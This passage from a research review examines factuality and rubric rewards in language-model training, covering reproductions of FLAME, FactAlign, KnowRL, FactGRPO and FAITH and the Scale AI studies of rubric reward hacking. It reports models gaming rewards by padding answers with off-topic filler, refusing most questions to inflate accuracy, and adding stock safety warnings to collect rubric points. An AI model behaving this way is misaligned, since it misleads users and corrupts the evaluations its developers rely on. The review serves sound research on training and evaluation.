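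They compared several rewards, including one adapted from Meta's. Their version replaces factual precision with a stricter test, which an answer passes only if it has no unsupported sentences. The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first three measures are from questions about a supplied document, averaged over two LLM judges. The last is a win rate on creative writing, which was not part of the factuality test.

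| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of rubric | Factual sentences per answer | Creative writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 20.8% |
| No unsupported sentences | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 10.8% |
| Adapted from Meta's | 71% | 55% | 8.9 | 20.6% |
| No unsupported sentences, rubric and relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 29.2% |
| Rubric alone | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 37.6% |

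The adapted Meta reward prevented most of the loss of detail that the strict test caused, but the answers still covered less of the rubric than the untrained model's. Adding the rubric to the reward raised coverage to 75%, and fewer answers contained unsupported sentences than before training. Using the rubric alone as the reward produced the highest coverage but also the most errors.

This comparison favours the rubric rewards somewhat, because the test rubrics came from the same process as the training rubrics. The creative writing results are more independent, although a judge's preference for length could have helped the models that wrote more. Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested only two small models.

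### Filtering the answer instead of counting its facts

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents calibration-aware generation, a method that uses no reward. It teaches a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps.

To create the training examples, the researchers had a model answer questions with its reasoning visible and used VeriScore to check the claims in each step. A step counted as reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or tone down content from unreliable steps, with instructions not to add anything new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and according to a GPT-5 check, 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original answer and reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned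 the model on these examples, then used a larger model to train smaller ones further.

This training method uses no score that a model could raise by adding general facts. However, rewriting will not correct an off-topic original answer, because the method selects content for reliability, not relevance.

Luo and colleagues compared their method with the two kinds of reinforcement learning, using F1@K averaged over five benchmarks. The table shows the fine-tuned models before any training from a larger model.

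| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |

The method also made the three Qwen3 models' answers 56% to 63% shorter. Given the higher scores, most of the lost text was probably unsupported or added no claims.

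Luo and colleagues call the recall component of F1@K "helpfulness", although irrelevant claims count fully toward it. They also compared how the models answered open-ended questions, and their method won most of the comparisons. The criteria were fluency, coherence and accuracy, so an accurate, well-written but off-topic answer about immigration law could have done well.

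## Five factuality training methods retested: 2026

Most results for factuality rewards come from the teams that designed them, and each team chose its own base model, test questions and metric. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods, including Meta's, which they call FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each experiment as its paper describes it, then trained all five methods on one model and scored the answers in the same way. No method's results reproduced in full, and in the shared test none gave a substantial gain over the untrained model.

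### What the five rewards credit

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) ranked several answers to each factual question by factual precision and trained the model to prefer the best to the worst. The method relies on a separate score for following instructions to keep answers detailed. When asked about the little-known Marianne McAndrew, the FLAME model wrote a fairly short biography, while a model with standard training wrote a detailed one with many errors.

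To avoid rewarding very short answers, *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels a whole answer good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence good only if the evidence supports all its claims. Even an answer without errors needs more than 60 supported claims to score above 0.75, so the whole-answer label also rewards length.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains on short questions with known answers. In the version that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer earns 1. Supported facts in the reasoning can offset part of the penalty for a wrong answer.

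FactGRPO's reward combines factual precision with a small bonus when a judge prefers the answer to the base model's. The reward credits supported claims on any subject.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses short questions. An answer earns 1 point for matching the reference answer. In the reproduction, an answer matched if it contained the reference or the reference contained it, so a fragment of the right answer could earn the point. A second term adds or subtracts up to 2 points depending on how the model did in six earlier attempts at the question. As the formula is written, this term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cannot favour a better answer over a worse one.

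### Rebuilding the original experiments

The table compares published results with those of Amatya and colleagues. Arrows show the change from before to after training. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy figures exclude questions the model declined to answer.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore, biographies | 47.9% | 54.2% |
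| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100, in points | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on SimpleQA | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FactGRPO | Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH | Precision gain from reinforcement learning, in points | +1.20 | +0.33 |

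Some of these failures are stronger evidence against the method than others. FLAME's factuality gain replicated, although its lead over standard training on biographies was 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not replicate. But Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, and OpenAI had retired the judge they used, so the reproduction used substitutes for both. One training run is not enough to tell how much of the gap the substitutes caused.

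The released FactAlign model beat its base model by 2.7 points on 190 questions. The method failed when Amatya and colleagues retrained it without the general-purpose preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, and they conclude that the gain depends on this data. That explanation is doubtful, because removing the data in the original study lowered the score by only 0.4 points, from 61.74 to 61.33.

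The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and the reward barely rose. Before testing the model, Amatya and colleagues predicted a gain far below the published one. They say that a result from such a short run does not refute the method.

They also wrote to all five teams about differences between the released code and the papers. Only the FAITH team had replied by publication. It supplied missing data for a step that corrects answers using retrieved documents, and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

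### One model and one metric

For the shared test, Amatya and colleagues used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Meta had used. The long-form prompts were 495 requests for biographies and 253 instructions from AlpacaFact. They scored the answers with VeriScore, then again with a relevance filter, for which a language model labelled each claim relevant or irrelevant.

Judging by the published averages, irrelevant claims earn no credit here but still count in T, whereas SAFE filters them out. Precision therefore falls by roughly the share of an answer's claims that are irrelevant. The table gives the results for the 490 biographies that every model answered.

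| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1@20, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

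Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's filtered precision, which came from answers of about three words. The other was FactGRPO's filtered F1@20, which was 0.017 higher. On AlpacaFact, no method improved significantly.

Most of the change in scores came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. KnowRL's precision was already low, at 27.0%, before reinforcement learning, the later stage that uses rewards. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% for the untrained model to 23.6% after fine-tuning and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changed long-form precision and F1@K by less than three points.

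Scoring each model's answers with each reward gave similar results. After adjusting for length, FLAME's factuality reward was lower for FLAME's own answers than for the untrained model's. FactGRPO's reward was highest for FactGRPO's answers, but only because every other model failed that reward's format check. If training hardly raised the rewards, the test provides little evidence about what harder training would produce.

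The set-up also put some methods at a disadvantage. Amatya and colleagues updated only a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model. They trained each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. In the shared test, FLAME's fine-tuning examples included text by a different model, Llama-2-70B. Lin and colleagues had warned against training on text from another source. In their pilot study, a small model had a FActScore of 37.9% after training on its own biographies, but 35.7% after training on more accurate ones written with access to reference documents.

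The shared test is therefore good evidence that a scaled-down reproduction of these methods brings little benefit, but it does not show that the full versions fail.

### Filler before and after training

The models that wrote full answers each included filler claims in 178 to 223 of their 490 biographies. The relevance filter lowered these models' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on AlpacaFact.

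The untrained model also wrote filler, and its precision fell by 6.8 and 12.7 points. FactGRPO's precision fell by only 4.1 points on biographies, and about 36% of its biographies contained filler, the bottom of the range. Filler in a trained model's answers is therefore not enough to show reward hacking, and a better test is whether the share of filler grew during training.

Judging roughly from the averages, the filter rejected about 12% of the untrained model's supported claims on biographies and 11% of FactGRPO's. On AlpacaFact, it rejected 20% of the untrained model's and 25% of FactGRPO's, while the other three methods with full answers stayed at 19% to 20%. FactGRPO's higher rate on AlpacaFact could be an early sign of the drift that Chen and colleagues saw, but it comes from a single short run and appears on only one of the two question sets.

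Amatya and colleagues describe FactGRPO as open to reward hacking because its average reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. This correlation does not show that the model learned to write filler because of the reward.

Their examples show how the reward could teach this. In a first run without the relevance term, the model often admitted that it knew nothing about a person and then changed the subject. The precision term was S/(T + 1), as in Meta's reward.

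| Biography requested | What the answer described | Precision term |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | What garden designers do | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his first name and surname | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen, artist | Other Japanese artists | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

A biography with that run's average claim counts would score about 0.39, less than half the score of the answer about garden designers. If the answer had ended after the disclaimer that the model had no information about Suarez, it would have scored zero, although the disclaimer was its only useful part.

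Amatya and colleagues then repeated the run with the relevance term, which is worth at most 0.1, and found no measurable benefit. The judge preferred the trained model's answer in about a third of cases, so the term added only 0.03 to the average reward. The same term helped in Meta's longer training, so it may need more steps to take effect.

VeriScore also gave credit for repetition and for phrases that aren't claims. From FactAlign's biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it extracted the claim that she was a community leader twice, the second time with "an" instead of "a", and marked both as supported. For the singer Mindy Smith, it counted the bare song titles "One Moment More" and "Come to Jesus" as supported claims.

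### High precision from almost no text

FAITH had the opposite problem. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims and had the highest precision of any model but the lowest F1@20.

FAITH's score on AlpacaFact depended on whether answers with no claims were counted. Amatya and colleagues gave these answers a precision of zero, which put FAITH's average at 10.1%, the lowest of all the models. Leaving them out raises the average to 78.1%, above the next-best model's 62.4%. The ratio of these averages implies that only about 13% of FAITH's answers contained any claim that VeriScore could extract. Neither average describes the answers well, because the higher one omits those without claims and the lower one scores them as if they made only false claims.

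The FActScore software's penalty for very short answers is meant for cases like this, but Lin and colleagues switched it off when they tested FLAME. They assumed that their separate helpfulness test would cover missing detail.

Before training, the FAITH model's biographies averaged 274 words. Fine-tuning on short reference answers cut the average to 3 words, and it stayed there after reinforcement learning, so the model did not learn brevity from its reward. Its high precision reflects a flaw in the measure that it was not trained to exploit.

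FAITH's inclusion in this test is also debatable. Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers to factual questions, and did not test biographies. Amatya and colleagues included long answers because Dong and colleagues' paper presents FAITH as a general method for improving factuality. The results are more useful as a warning about precision than as an assessment of FAITH.

### Higher accuracy from more refusals

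A model can also raise its accuracy by declining questions, if the metric counts only the questions it attempts. KnowRL's reward encourages this. Leaving aside credit for format and reasoning, an attempt with probability p of being correct earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, while declining earns 1. Declining is therefore better whenever p is below two thirds. For a model that is right 2% of the time, an attempt earns −0.94 on average.

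Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. The numbers of attempts below follow from its refusal rates.

| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Questions attempted | 449 | 35 |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.00% | 5.71% |

Accuracy nearly tripled to 5.71%, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The 5.71% is very uncertain because it is based on so few correct answers.

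Ren and colleagues report that their model refused more often and describe this as intended, because they want it to recognise what it does not know. In their later results, the refusal rate on SimpleQA rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. By subtraction, the share of correct answers stayed at about 1.7%, but accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.09% to 2.81%. Although giving fewer wrong answers is a benefit, the rise in accuracy could wrongly suggest that the model had become better at answering.

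When Ren and colleagues penalised refusals as heavily as wrong answers, refusals rose at first, then fell as the model learned to guess. Wrong answers ended up at 78.7%. The researchers describe this guessing as reward hacking.

The outcome also depended on the training settings. In four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs, the model ended up refusing about 97% to 100% of the time. Each of these runs either used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, or skipped the initial fine-tuning. In a run with the paper's learning rate and the initial fine-tuning, refusals stayed near 0.2% during training. The reward encourages constant refusal, but training does not always produce it.

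FLAME showed a smaller version of the same effect in the shared test. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the FLAME-trained model was correct on 21.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 18.1% for the untrained model. But it declined more questions and answered 32 correctly, two fewer than the untrained model.

### How the scoring changed the results

Several scoring choices changed the results more than any method that produced full answers did. One was the value of K in F1@K. On the same biographies, the untrained model scored 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. Amatya and colleagues set K to 20, the median number of claims in an earlier set of models' answers. When they added the second FactGRPO run to that set, the median rose to 23, and FactGRPO's one significant gain was no longer significant.

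Changing the evidence source had a larger effect. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results cut the untrained model's precision from 35.1% to 14.0%. FLAME and FactGRPO, which had scored slightly below the untrained model with web search, scored above it with Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's difference was significant. An article about one garden designer would support few general facts about garden design, so this result is further evidence that FactGRPO's biographies had not drifted toward general facts more than the untrained model's.

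The choice of LLM judge also affected grades on the short questions. Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the untrained model. When VeriScore extracted claims twice from the same answers, it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them.

To check VeriScore's labels, two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims without seeing the labels. Where the two agreed, they confirmed the label for 97% of the claims marked as supported but only 65% of those marked as unsupported. The precision scores are therefore probably too low.

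The relevance filter was similarly uneven. Of the claims it kept, 99% were relevant, but so were 45% of those it removed. The researchers had agreed to choose "irrelevant" whenever they were unsure, which favours the filter, so a neutral rule might have revealed more mistakes. They also agreed with each other on relevance only 84% of the time.

The drops in precision after filtering are therefore upper bounds. If 55% of the removed claims were really filler, the drops would be about 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on AlpacaFact. These estimates are rough because the 55% comes from a small sample that combines both question sets and all six models.

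Even after this correction, about 3% of all the claims in the untrained model's biographies would be filler, and about 7% on AlpacaFact. Wan and colleagues found only 0.22% in answers from other models. One reason for the difference may be that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is small and knew little about many of the people. Another is a stricter standard, under which a claim counted as irrelevant if it was mainly about a related person or place, or gave a detail nobody asked for.

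Song and colleagues' reasons for leaving a relevance filter out of VeriScore included the absence of off-topic answers and the filter's mistakes. These models do give off-topic answers, but the filter still makes mistakes. It can show that a model's answers contain filler, but it is too inaccurate to measure small differences between models.

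## Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse: medical and science training, 2026

A model can score well on a rubric with an answer that is bloated, partly wrong and hard to use, even though rubrics give no credit for off-topic text. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models at Scale AI on medical and science rubrics and found two ways this happens. The grader can give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or it can grade correctly against a rubric that leaves out much of what makes an answer good.

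### From rubric to reward

The grader is a language model, and the reward is the usual rubric score with one change: instead of losing points for a fault, an answer earns them by avoiding it. If w is a criterion's weight, which is negative for faults, and g is 1 when the criterion holds for the answer and 0 otherwise, then:

R = (Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / Σ |w|

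All the weights in the study's data were positive, so criteria about faults rewarded the absence of a fault, as in "contains no medically incorrect statements". Here is an invented rubric for the question "What should I do about a mild sunburn?"

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cooling the skin | 5 | met | met |
| Advises staying out of the sun | 3 | met | met |
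| Explains when to see a doctor | 2 | not met | met |
| Contains no incorrect medical statements | 1 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 9/11 = 0.82 | 10/11 = 0.91 |

The long answer scores higher despite containing a false statement. Its score would be the same with ten false statements or five extra paragraphs on the history of sunscreen.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Reinforcement learning worked as in Meta's study, except that the model wrote 16 answers to each question instead of four. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. In a sample of 500 questions, each had about 26 criteria.

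For each subject, they did one training run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The panel's verdicts matched those of human experts about as well as experts match each other.

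### Credit for criteria that were not met

To measure the first failure, the researchers saved the model every 25 training steps and identified the criteria that the grader credited at each save but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If the new credits are worth 40 points and all three judges reject 10 points' worth, the rate is 25%.

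| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of new credits given by mistake can rise even if the model has not learned to exploit the grader. Once a model has met the criteria within its reach, it has few new credits left to earn correctly, so the grader's ordinary mistakes account for a larger share of the new credits it receives.

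The reward curves are better evidence. In the medical run with the weak grader, the reward kept rising, but the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.21 to 0.29 at step 200, then fell to 0.28. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.32 and stayed there. These scores aren't corrected for length, unlike those on the later HealthBench Professional. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

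The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into six types.

| What the grader accepted | Share |
|---|---|
| One part of a criterion that requires several | 32.9% |
| The right broad topic instead of the specific claim | 21.1% |
| A statement that the answer only implied | 17.9% |
| A claim without the required reason or qualification | 16.6% |
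| A related but different concept | about 8% |
| Fewer items than the criterion requires | about 3% |

Of these grading mistakes, giving credit for the broad topic is the most similar to rewarding filler in the earlier cases. For example, one criterion requires the answer to explain that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, but a grader making this mistake might accept the remark that pregnancy changes the blood. General statements can then earn credit meant for specific ones, much as facts about immigration law did in Meta's early experiment.

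The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for such errors directly by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the grader still gives credit.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer Qwen3 models. It used a different outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it is not a fully independent replication because it also comes from Scale AI and uses RubricHub. In medicine, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training grader, climbed to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every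 science answer by then ran to the length limit, so some of the fall in science may come from truncated answers.

### A correct grader and an incomplete rubric

The strong grader mostly gave credit where it was deserved, but the answers still got worse in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained medical model with the original on 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. Neither comparison was a tie on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the original without it, while the reverse happened on 8.

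The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The table shows their average ratings before and after training, on the study's own medical questions and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Study's questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
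| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

Completeness improved on both sets, but correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. The effect was much weaker on HealthBench, where the rubric-free judges preferred the original model on only 57% of questions, excluding ties.

Training with the weak grader lowered the overall rating by about 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science, compared with about 1 and 0.3 for the strong grader. Even in the best case, science with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model made without a rubric.

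### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the rubrics reward answers far more for what they include than for what they avoid. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts, warnings and formatting that an answer should have, but can't list every way it could be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong. The team used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics by what each one checks. The last two columns give the weighted share of criteria met before and after training with the strong grader.

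| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

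The first five kinds reward an answer for including something and carry 90.2% of the weight, while the last two reward it for avoiding something and carry 8.6%. The rest fit neither group. The biggest gain was in safety warnings, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can supply with one stock sentence. Specific facts, which take knowledge, improved by about a third as much.

The rubric also did little to discourage mistakes. Inclusion criteria added about 13.4 points to the trained model's score, while doing slightly worse on avoidance criteria lowered it by less than 0.2 points. If the model had failed every avoidance criterion, its score would have dropped from 42.7% to about 38%, still far above the original model's 29.2%.

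The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect claims rose. To control for question difficulty, the researchers compared answers to the same question from different stages of training. Scores on inclusion criteria correlated with length (0.53) and with the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but almost not at all with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). Scores on avoidance criteria did not correlate with length.

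Higher-scoring answers tended to contain more errors because they made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. Factual precision would not reflect this increase, but a patient would still read more false statements in the longer answer.

### Length and the limits of the evidence

Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to see whether the answers improved, and they ran each set-up only once.

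The rubric-free judges were also biased, because their instructions favoured shorter answers. The conciseness and relevance scales penalised padding, and the correctness scale counted errors, with one or two mistakes earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. An answer three times as long with the same error rate would therefore get a lower correctness rating. The instructions also told judges to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many readers would agree with that ranking, but no people compared the answers, and judges with other instructions might have preferred the original model less often than 78.4% of the time.

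*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the causes more directly. It also finds that rubric training makes answers less appropriate, but a variant with answers 42% shorter was no better. Changing the rubric's weights didn't help either. With the changed weights, the medical model scored 25.3 for appropriateness, compared with 54.1 before any training. A model trained to imitate good answers from the same dataset scored 66.3, so the data was not the problem. The paper attributes the decline to adding up separate criteria and calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". Its alternative, ProRubric, combines related criteria into larger protocols for the grader to apply. With the same length limit for both methods, ProRubric won 83% of decided comparisons with ordinary rubric training in medicine and 79% in science.

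If changing the weights does not help, the imbalance between inclusion and avoidance is probably not the whole explanation. Avoiding errors can also be given more weight only if the rubric already has a criterion for it.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also provides evidence that rubric graders do not reward length for its own sake. Although longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, one group of models averaged 0.875 with answers of about 230 characters, while another averaged 0.868 with about 520. The graders rewarded the criteria covered, and some models covered them in fewer words. But all of those answers were far shorter than 5,778 characters, and the result is weak evidence about a model that has learned to add text until it meets one more criterion.

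Researchers can study the cause of grader errors in a controlled way by giving a grader known biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which let them observe when a model began to exploit each bias.

### Better graders, earlier stopping and random omission

The most obvious remedy is a stronger grader, which prevented most of the wrongly awarded credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. But it costs more to run and cannot penalise a fault that the rubric does not mention.

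Developers can also stop training before the answers get worse, if they can tell when that will happen. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a panel. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write that way unprompted. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But the panel scored the answers with a rubric, so the signal can't be used to detect that the rubric itself is incomplete.

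Yang, Guo and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies only one criterion then gets no reward on steps that omit it. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score Sonnet gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still fell after their peak, but less steeply. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better than choosing them independently, because no near-duplicate remained to reward the same trick.

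*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Random omission cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote, and Sonnet also graded with rubrics, so these results provide little evidence about faults that the rubrics overlook.

### Rubrics that change during training

Another approach is to add criteria as the model's faults appear. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) show why this is needed in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, using a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mention limewater turning milky. An answer that meets it gets full marks even if it adds the irrelevant fact that calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acidic conditions.

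In one method, a language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version during training. It describes differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new criteria, about eight per question. Some of these, such as "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", target padding.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on general questions. The last two columns are win rates on AlpacaEval, without and with an adjustment for length.

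| Training | Rubric score | Win rate | Win rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics, written by people | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Revised, by comparison with the original model | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Revised, by comparison with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. Revised rubrics raised the unadjusted rate by 24 or 25 points and the adjusted rate by 2 or 3. Revision helped, but most of the improvement still seems to come from longer answers. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric did almost as well on the adjusted rate and is much simpler.

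*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to search the web and write research reports, and revises the rubrics used to score them. GPT-4.1 first writes criteria from search results. During training, GPT-4.1 compares several reports on the same question and adds positive criteria for strengths the rubric overlooks and negative ones for common faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look precise.

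Without the revisions, the model's average score was up to 2 points lower. This comparison removed positive and negative criteria together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the negative ones. To limit costs, the method keeps only the criteria on which the reports' scores vary most. This may be risky, since Yang, Guo and colleagues found that giving more weight to criteria with varied verdicts was worse than leaving the weights alone. DR Tulu keeps replacing its criteria, though, which may reduce the risk.

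### Shorter answers from Health-SCORE

Rubric training does not always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed HealthBench's physician-written criteria into 29 reusable ones. A language model selects those that apply to each conversation, about 11 on average. The criteria include avoiding long, redundant or verbose answers and not inventing clinical information.

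| Model | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Original | 683 |
| Trained with five fixed criteria | 601 |
| Trained with HealthBench's own rubrics | 425 |
| Trained with Health-SCORE | 364 |

The criterion against verbosity cannot be the only reason, because answers also became much shorter with HealthBench's own rubrics. The task probably matters too. Training used questions about health data, and in many of them the user supplies information for the model to work with. In one example, a user asked for notes on a child's ear infection in a standard clinical format. The original model added examination findings that nobody had reported, while the trained model only arranged the facts it had. In such tasks, extra text is often invented, and a rubric can penalise it.

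Answer quality did not fall on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, where Health-SCORE did better than most other rewards and about as well as training on those rubrics directly. This depended on selecting the criteria relevant to each conversation. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 with selection and 0.051 when all 29 criteria were applied to every conversation.

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues warn that shorter answers can still contain shortcuts such as template phrases and excessive disclaimers. One of their own criteria could be exploited this way, since it gives credit for suggesting a visit to a healthcare provider. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the trained model gained most on safety warnings of this kind.

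A direct penalty for length is simpler. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that response length grew without limit when the reward had no such penalty and stayed stable when it had one. That result comes from questions about sound recordings, so it may not carry over to medical advice, where a length penalty could lead a model to leave out a necessary warning.

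### Padding in research reports

Research reports run to thousands of words, which leaves plenty of room for padding. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI-written reports about Chinese companies, industries and policies. Their rubrics group detailed checks under broader questions and average the results, so a question with more checks does not carry more weight.

Researchers added either 40% irrelevant text or duplicated paragraphs to 30 reports. Two LLM judges graded the padded reports, and the average change was between 0 and 1.1 points out of 100, too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers deleted the passages that answered one of the questions, the score for that question fell by about two thirds. The rubric therefore penalises missing content but not padding.

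The test was too small to rule out gains of up to about 3 points. Longer reports generally scored higher, and for one judge the trend predicts a gain of 3.1 points for a report 40% longer. Some of that trend may reflect better coverage. The researchers did not test empty elaboration on the right subject, which graders that accept a broad topic would be most likely to reward.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) tested shorter reports by having seven models repeat 24 research tasks with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by nearly half, from 2,252 words to 1,198, while its score fell by about an eighth, from 49.1% to 43.3%. The missing text may have been mostly padding, or the model may have written more efficiently when it had less space. Some models also changed places in the ranking, so the original order depended partly on how much each model wrote.

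## Adjusting scores for length: AlpacaEval and HealthBench Professional

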